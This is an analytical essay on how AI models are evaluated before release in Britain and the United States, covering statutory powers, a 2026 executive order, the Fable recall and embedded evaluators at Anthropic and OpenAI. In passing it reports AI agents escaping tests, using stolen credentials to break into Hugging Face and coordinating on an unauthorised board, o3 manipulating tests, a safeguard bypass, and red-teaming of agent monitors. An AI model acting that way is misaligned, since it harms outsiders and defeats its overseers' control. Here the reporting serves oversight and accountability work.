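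The institute was partly to blame, as it admitted at length. It had given the agents open access to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task seem impossible to solve within the intended scope. The institute said that its choices had to some extent enabled the behaviour, that the tested configurations were not on sale and that it had no clear sign of similar activity elsewhere. Those caveats help Anthropic and OpenAI, but they are fair, and a regulator with full statutory powers should include them too.

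The institute could also hardly have kept the incident secret. The agents had acted in public on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and had contacted people outside the institute. GitHub had to remove what they left behind and notify its users. The subject was already in the news because OpenAI had disclosed a breach by its own models on 21 July, as eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) recounts. An ordinary laboratory result is much easier to keep quiet, because only the institute and the developer know of it. The report is therefore weaker evidence of how the institute handles ordinary results than of how it handles accidents that outsiders have noticed. It also doesn't show whether the institute would publish bad news in time to spoil a launch, because Anthropic had already published its safety card for Mythos 5 by early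 July.

According to the report, the institute could switch off the filters because it was a "trusted testing partner". TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) had described the institute's researchers as free of the conflicts of interest they would face in industry. Their salaries create no such conflict, but the developers decide how long the institute remains a trusted partner. The institute asked METR, a non-profit evaluator, for an outside review of the incident, and was still settling its scope when the report was published. METR needs developers' cooperation for much of its own work, though here it would mainly be assessing the institute.

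The companies do not seem to have retaliated. The institute said it was continuing to work closely with both on the investigation. In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". The announcement doesn't name the developers, so one of the two companies could still have become less generous. But it suggests that a reviewer can name two of its most important partners in an embarrassing report and keep working. The institute had much less reason to believe this in 2024, when most companies had given it nothing.

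### The case for compulsory powers

The Ada Lovelace Institute has argued since 2024 that the voluntary system is inadequate. Companies had failed to supply models. When companies did provide access, the UK institute could usually only send prompts through a programming interface, without seeing the training data, and it could not stop a release whatever it found. The Ada Lovelace Institute's commentary proposed legal powers to compel access to models, training data and documentation, and to block models that seem too dangerous. It compared the existing arrangement to testing medicines by standards set by the drug company alone.

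The Ada Lovelace Institute also overstated the case when it held that testing is "only meaningful" if a regulator can withhold approval. A reviewer that can't block a product may still influence what happens to it by publishing findings, because customers, insurers and Parliament can act on them. Yet the powers the Institute listed did not include a right to publish over a company's objection. The Commons committee came closer to addressing the lack of published findings when it asked, in the same month, for a list of tested models with the results and the changes requested.

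The UK institute's budget is £66 million, while the Ada Lovelace Institute estimates that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year.

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised legislation. In its reply to the Commons committee, it said it would shortly consult on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models and would put the institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. A statutory footing need not include compulsory powers, since Parliament can establish a body in law and protect its remit without letting it demand anything from anyone. The government's stated aim was to strengthen the institute's "voluntary collaboration role" with developers.

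In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. In the reply, *AI Security Institute* (2025), Clark did not mention such powers and said that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. The government had still not begun consulting on its AI bill at the end of August, when the Ada Lovelace Institute was proposing tests for it, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025).

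Under regulation at the point of use, the health regulator deals with AI in hospitals, the financial regulator with AI in banks, and so on. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gave the same answer in April 2026 to a question about independent safety assessments for systems with dangerous offensive abilities. The institute's own incident report shows a limit of this approach, because the agents targeted outsiders during testing, before anyone had used them in a hospital or a bank. The institute warned that harm may arise inside laboratories and other settings with privileged access.

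### What ministers told Parliament

In February 2026 Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that he had seen no reason to reform the institute's design, though he would keep it under review. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, said that AI, unlike medicines, does not need approval before release in Britain. Narayan replied that the institute examines models before release and regulators enforce the law afterwards, which he called "an appropriate starting position".

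He gave a fuller defence to the Business and Trade Committee on 8 July. He said that, to his knowledge, no country outside the United States had obtained pre-deployment access through statute. Britain was the only such country with pre-deployment access to the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, he said, and it had gained this by building an institute that companies found worth working with. He argued that anyone proposing a different mechanism should have to show that it would work better, but said he was "not at all ruling out" a statutory footing in future.

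This is a reasonable argument against haste but a weaker one against compulsion, which governments have hardly tried and which has therefore had little chance to build a record of success. Narayan also called Britain's access "very tenuous" and agreed that the institute could not stop a release. The chair, Liam Byrne, had already said that the United States had recently delayed British access to certain advanced models. Such delays could prevent even a willing company from sharing a model.

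On the same day, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned Narayan's superior, Liz Kendall, for about two hours. The MPs asked about research funding, online safety, drug prices, mobile networks and data centres. The committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) contains no question about the institute's powers.

In July, the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when it identified harm (MLex, *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*, 2026). OpenAI's incident that month prompted the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee to write to Narayan on 4 September, asking whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

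Three days later Byrne complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) wrote that his committee had asked in July to meet the institute for its inquiry into AI, and that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute had then proposed a date when Parliament would not be sitting. This could have been poor diary management at a busy time, but it made it harder for MPs to question the institute. Such questioning is one of the few ways to hold an institute to account if it can't publish much of what it learns.

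### Partial powers and a refusal

The government's position shifted slightly in October. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", according to the Cabinet Office, but he was still appealing to developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the purpose as learning how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats, with detailed rules to follow in secondary legislation after consultation.

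Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause more broadly. She writes that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests themselves and penalise those that refuse. Smith opposes the clause, so she has reason to stress its reach. Even on her reading, the power would depend on a link to essential services, for example when an energy company builds on a developer's model and the developer becomes a critical supplier. It would not be a general right to see every frontier model before release. eWeek points out that a bare model and an agent with tools and network access pose different risks, so Parliament would also have to decide what a compulsory test covers.

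Byrne's committee, by then renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. The committee lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British AI safety. It warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Other gaps concern independent verification of safety claims, mandatory incident reporting and a power to halt deployment. None of the ten is about publishing the institute's own findings.

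On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that he rejected calls for a law requiring independent testing. He argued that most frontier development takes place in the United States and China, and that Britain could lose access to the technology if it made rules alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

The Ada Lovelace Institute had anticipated this objection, arguing that Britain could make access a condition of doing business in a market of nearly 70 million people, which companies would be reluctant to abandon. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the European Union. Developers released the great majority on time in both places. The EU has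 a binding AI law and Britain does not, so the four-point difference gives a very rough idea of how many more releases stricter rules delay or prevent, although European privacy and competition law may account for part of it.

Those figures concern products for customers, but the institute wants access to unreleased models. A law that made testing a condition of sale in Britain would apply only once a company wanted to sell there. The company could launch in America first and submit the model to Britain afterwards. The institute would then be certain to see every model sold in Britain, but it might see some later than it does now.

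## The 2026 US executive order and its unpublished testing rules

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a second way for the US government to see models before release. It left the US institute's agreements with developers in place but gave the leading roles to the Treasury and the security agencies. An executive order directs federal agencies, and without a statute behind it, it can't make a company hand anything over. This one does not revive the 2023 reporting duty, which Trump had repealed.

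### What section 3 provides

The text, published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the agencies 60 days to set up a process with four steps:

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", which include its ability to break into computer systems.
2. They set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, makes this determination after consulting other officials.
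3. A developer can ask whether a model it is building meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, mainly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. The definition does not include biological or chemical capabilities, so a model that gave expert help with a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it.

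The order makes government access subject to confidentiality, "use, and nondisclosure requirements" but leaves the details to be worked out. These requirements presumably restrain officials more than companies, since they are conditions on the government's access. The agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order contains nothing about publishing them.

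Section 3 also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing". Two clauses in section 5 have attracted less notice. One preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used such a power ten days later. The other provides that the order creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so a developer that disputes a designation can't sue under it.

Trump was due to sign a nearly identical order in May. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had already invited AI executives to the ceremony, but cancelled it after overnight lobbying by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" on America's lead over China. The May draft allowed up to 90 days of government access and, like the signed order, ruled out licensing.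 The lobbying therefore shortened the review but did not make it any more voluntary on paper.

### The framework nobody has published

A White House official said on 3 August that the agencies had completed the voluntary framework by the deadline. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). The next day officials went through the framework with invited companies. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount*, and no official text seems to have appeared since.

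Outsiders know about the rules only from leaks. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites people familiar with the briefing, who say the rules cover closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, with neither term clearly defined. They say developers should submit a model as close to launch-ready as possible, which would reduce the risk of testing an unfinished version, as happened with o1. Officials from several agencies run the review in a high-security environment that logs every use of the model, and the company's own employees may have limited access to it during the review. If the detail about employee access is right, the framework affects internal use of unreleased models, which most access agreements do not cover.

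Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that open-weight models are exempt. The exemption has some logic, since the government needs no permission to test an open model after release, but by then nobody can recall the model.

The government has not published a list of participants. Nolan reports that the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, adds Microsoft. Neither account mentions xAI, though it has an agreement with the US institute and may have been among the companies they did not name. There is also no public record of which models any company has submitted under the framework.

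### Arguments over secrecy

There is a good case for keeping the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well or badly on them, and a list of the hacking skills that most worry the NSA would be useful to an attacker. A private arrangement is also quick, which mattered because the models were improving fast. The agencies wrote the framework in two months, while a statute might take years. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that early access may help agencies find vulnerabilities and routes to abuse sooner. It also warns that gathering sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems would create a tempting target.

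These reasons are much weaker for the framework itself. An attacker would learn little from knowing how long a review lasts, who runs it, what officials must keep confidential or how a company becomes a trusted partner. The White House has given no specific reason for withholding these terms.

The order also lets the NSA both help write the standard and apply it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that no outsider can then catch the agency's errors. It proposes having the assessments checked by federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already hold secret defence contracts and take no money from AI developers. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, since early access to a powerful model is commercially valuable and no company can currently tell whether it qualifies. Both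 proposals are hard to reject on security grounds because they would leave the tests classified.

Large developers also saw the rules first, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that in September more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest companies. Companies that have not seen the rules can't plan around them. Smaller developers told Nolan they feared that customers would come to prefer "government-approved" closed models. But the exemption for open models may help some of these developers by sparing them a review, so the net effect on competition is uncertain.

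### The recall of Anthropic's models

Whether the framework is voluntary depends on what happens to a company that declines. The best evidence of this comes from the weeks before the framework was finished.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. The US government and the UK institute had both helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including those on its own staff, access to either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend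 access to Fable 5* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models found the same flaws, and that all eight models the company tried could produce the same demonstration. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents this account alongside a much graver one from Sacks, who said that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic's claim about other models is specific, and others could check it if they had the Amazon report. Sacks's claim is harder to assess because the government has not published its analysis.

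The government's authority came from export law. Commerce can privately notify a company, through an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Commerce had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein describes this case as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

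It is doubtful that the law reaches that far. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, yet applied to every foreign national. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Fable's users receive answers but never see the model's weights or code. Commerce could reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. The essay finds this unconvincing because the same rules do not treat finished software as released merely because an expert could laboriously reconstruct its source code. Rozenshtein considers the authority more plausible, especially for weights and dangerous outputs. But he also notes that the House of Representatives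 passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that existing law does not cover it.

The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Three days later Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to approved US organisations, and on 30 June it withdrew all the controls. Commerce had kept a widely used product off the market for 18 days on a legal theory that no court had tested.

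### OpenAI's limited launch

Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners, but did not order it to do so. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed and released the model to about 20 companies on 26 June. The company had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

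OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) puts it more mildly, describing partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". OpenAI added that such a process should not become the long-term default. The US institute ran more tests while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions, and the model went on general sale on 9 July. When reporters described this as a green light, a White House official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release.

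The official was right about the law, since nobody has identified a legal duty that OpenAI would have broken by launching in June. But the government had taken Anthropic's best models off the market two weeks earlier, and OpenAI had good reason to think it could be next. Fear probably doesn't fully explain OpenAI's cooperation, because a source told Axios that the company had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's models were withdrawn. OpenAI also wanted influence over the framework that the agencies were still writing.

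In July a member of Congress asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway (S&P Global (2026)). Developers may lawfully decline a review, but a senior official has told them to expect export controls if they do. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, calls the result "de facto licensing". That goes a little too far, since the government has not said that every covered model needs its approval. However, a licensing law would at least specify what a company had to do to get a licence, whereas the order's testing rules are unpublished.

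### The Pentagon's blacklist

The government had already used its buying power against Anthropic. In March the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk, which limits the use of its products by military agencies and defence contractors. The dispute was over terms of use. Anthropic had refused contract language that it thought would allow mass surveillance and autonomous weapons (Fortune, 2026), and nobody accused it of withholding a model from evaluators.

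The designation still matters to a company deciding whether to cooperate with testers, because it shows that the government will impose heavy commercial costs in a dispute with a developer. Anthropic could also challenge the designation in court, and was doing so when Rozenshtein wrote in June. A court that decides such a case normally gives its reasons.

### What pressure obtained

The government obtained substantial concessions from Anthropic in 18 days. The company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests than before. It also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside them, computing power, and prompt warning of serious jailbreaks. The US institute is not known to have secured as much through any memorandum. Some of these commitments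 formalised what Anthropic already did, and the company had publicly supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, so another developer might have conceded less.

Most of these concessions concern models and safeguards. As far as is publicly known, the June letter did not require Anthropic to produce internal records or make its managers answer questions, as Ofcom can require of an online service. Export controls restrict who may use a model, so they have most force when a company wants to sell it. They give officials much less power over a developer that keeps a model secret and lets only its American staff use it.

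Anthropic could not know in advance what would trigger the letter or what would end it. Kessler told Congress that the letter had not needed review by other departments. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of general rules. Rozenshtein, writing while the models were still offline, wanted Congress to set standards and a process for such decisions. Both criticisms apply even if the government was right about the danger.

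In June, White House officials told the US institute to pause public reports on its model reviews while the agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. The institute published assessments of two Chinese models in July, so the pause was either short or selective. If the report is accurate, it is direct evidence that the government, rather than a developer threatening to withdraw access, has stopped the institute from publishing.

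The institute tested both the original and the improved safeguards on Fable. The public learned the result from Anthropic, which announced that the government's researchers agreed both sets were "extraordinarily strong". The institute may well have thought so, but it has not published the tests. In its account, Anthropic doesn't explain why the government had needed to withdraw a model whose original safeguards were that strong.

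## Private evaluators placed inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit evaluator, access close to that of its own staff. A month later OpenAI admitted four outside organisations on stricter terms. No law required either company to do this. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had promised to take in "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with employee-like access. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised the same. Both companies had also joined a White House pact on outside audits that month.

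### How outside testing used to work

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, according to *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) by Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers. In 2025 METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. METR still caught o3 manipulating tests in its own favour, but thought that more effort might have drawn higher scores from the models. That year OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it reported outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant".

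METR gained more access to Anthropic by reviewing the company's own risk reports. In its first review, in October 2025, METR read unredacted internal material, sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees. In its second, in March 2026, METR read the full text of Anthropic's report and judged the company's redactions against four criteria (METR, 2026).

Early in 2026, METR also ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. METR reported privately to the companies, which approved any non-public information it disclosed. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

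Apollo Research argued in September that testing a finished model misses too much. A model can do serious harm inside the company developing it long before launch, and the danger depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo's main example was an incident at OpenAI that July, in which AI agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers. No test of a final version could have caught it, because it happened much earlier in development.

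### METR at Anthropic

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools. Amodei had said that embedded evaluators would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks.

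Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents the arrangement as a partial substitute for publication. The company says it can't release everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the evidence to evaluators, who report their conclusions to the public. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. It also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture. Its other evaluators get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

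Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators who hold its shares. METR is funded mainly by donations, does not take them from employees of frontier developers, and says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It does use a significant amount of free computing on the developers' models. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so losing Anthropic's goodwill would not bankrupt it, but it would lose its access and, with it, much of the work its donors fund.

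Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has at its discretion. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of METR's people.

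The point about revocation is right, and METR could not fix the problem by hiring more or different people. The social ties are a separate problem, since an evaluator may go easy on friends even when nobody threatens its access. But neither problem means that METR has been lenient, and its published findings about Anthropic suggest it has not.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit research laboratory, and Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI and the assessors agreed a separate subject for each:

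| Assessor | Subject | Announced form |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly subvert their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and the quality of its monitoring | Two assessments |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks; one public report |
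| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Reinforcement learning is the reward-based part of post-training. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the run OpenAI selected, but it can't switch to another run if the first appears to have no problems.

Transluce has published the most detailed terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, as well as raw chains of thought, selected tests and a large number of past transcripts. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.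 Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies equipment and a workspace.

Transluce controls its own conclusions. OpenAI receives the report before release and may ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also gets the complete, unredacted findings.

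Transluce has also agreed not to publish results about internal-only models. This is a serious restriction, because access to such models is one of the main reasons for putting evaluators inside a company. If Transluce finds that an unreleased model deceives its supervisors, it can tell the board's committee but not the public. The restriction protects commercial secrets, but a company could keep using a dangerous model internally for months without anyone outside learning of the finding.

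Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI is an example of how the companies and evaluators are trying to protect confidential information without allowing censorship. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It calls this right to describe the limits of its work "meta-transparency". *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes OpenAI's agreement to this as essential to the pilot.

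OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Such delays are normal for unrepaired security flaws, but they harm the public more when the finding concerns a model about to go on sale, because customers may adopt the product before they can read the report. Anthropic and METR have not announced a similar provision in their agreement.

The pilots end after a few weeks or months, so OpenAI can drop an assessor it dislikes by declining to renew. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they had not settled the details when Transluce announced it.

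Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR also found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise. He is less sure about Goodfire, whose role looks to him like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If the report is right, Goodfire is clearly willing to disappoint OpenAI, but it might receive another offer, which gives it an unusual interest in the company's good opinion.

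### What METR has published about its hosts

METR has published several adverse findings about companies that gave it access. The earliest clear example is from May 2026, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its models posed little risk of catastrophe by automating AI research. METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. It then prepared an updated review that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and published both versions with a list of the differences, so readers could see what METR had thought before the company responded. It also promised a further review if Anthropic's public revision differed from what it expected in any way that affected its opinion.

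In July, OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI to investigate, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). Their report, which METR published in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes agents that coordinated the attack for days on an unauthorised message board.

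*METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that about 1,200 separate agents found the board and 700 of them joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. OpenAI had published its own technical report, but Mowshowitz thought it mostly confirmed what people already knew and contained little about the company's decisions. He found METR's account far more alarming. OpenAI had invited the investigators and could have refused them, so this is good evidence that a reviewer admitted by consent can embarrass its host. However, outsiders already knew that something had gone wrong, as they had with the UK institute's incident report that month.

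OpenAI kept working with METR afterwards. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found "a number of novel vulnerabilities". A similar exercise at Anthropic in March had also found several. OpenAI then included METR in the November programme.

METR's most important findings about Anthropic came on 5 November. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version of the same report, in which the central estimate was just below two and Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's indicators implied an acceleration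 of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This adverse finding became public almost four months after that date.

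A companion paper, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates the speed-up. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. METR worked from records and interviews between 12 August and 29 October and did not ask to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected.

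Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions but redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR warned that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary.

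That defence is plausible, since a detailed account of how one laboratory doubled its pace would be useful to others. The redactions are harder to describe as narrow, because Anthropic could redact *any* non-public information, according to METR's notice. However, the assessment began two months before the October announcement and may have run under different terms.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued in September that publishing conclusions alone is not enough. She points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make standardised claims an outsider could verify. Financial auditors check accounts against rules that readers know, but METR's readers have no such rules, so they need the evidence to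 judge whether its reasoning is sound.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

By 2 October the press was reporting that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers who dealt with outside evaluators, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over the alleged sharing of sensitive information, some of which may have gone to an outside safety organisation (Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026)). A week later both sides gave their accounts in public.

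OpenAI said that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed for the way he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The company gave him no further details. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said that Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material.

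*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both accounts, which don't directly contradict each other. An employee can have a duty to talk to an evaluator and still send it something he shouldn't. OpenAI has good reason to control what information leaves the company, and evaluators are targets too. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys earlier in 2026, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But OpenAI has not said publicly what the three disclosed, so outsiders can't tell whether it punished them for a real leak or for being inconveniently candid.

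Unlike Ofcom or the FTC, METR can't compel anyone to answer its questions, and some of what it needs to know is known to employees but not written down. During METR's November assessment of Anthropic, for example, one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the company's speed-up. That remark weakened the case that AI was responsible, and METR could not have learned this from benchmark scores.

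At OpenAI, Apollo Research may not publish information from conversations with employees unless the company formally attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. The rule is sensible because one engineer's recollection may be wrong, and a company that signs an attestation is easier to hold to account than an unnamed employee. But when the information reflects badly on OpenAI, the company has a strong reason to refuse to attest. Apollo Research can report the refusal, but readers still won't know what information was withheld.

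OpenAI's policy on raising concerns prohibits retaliation and confirms that employees may report to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and California's attorney general. METR is not a government agency, so an engineer who wants to tell it about an overruled warning has to guess which details OpenAI would treat as a breach of trust. A regulator's order to answer would give the engineer a defence against that charge, but a question from METR would not.

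## Nuclear inspectors' powers and what they publish

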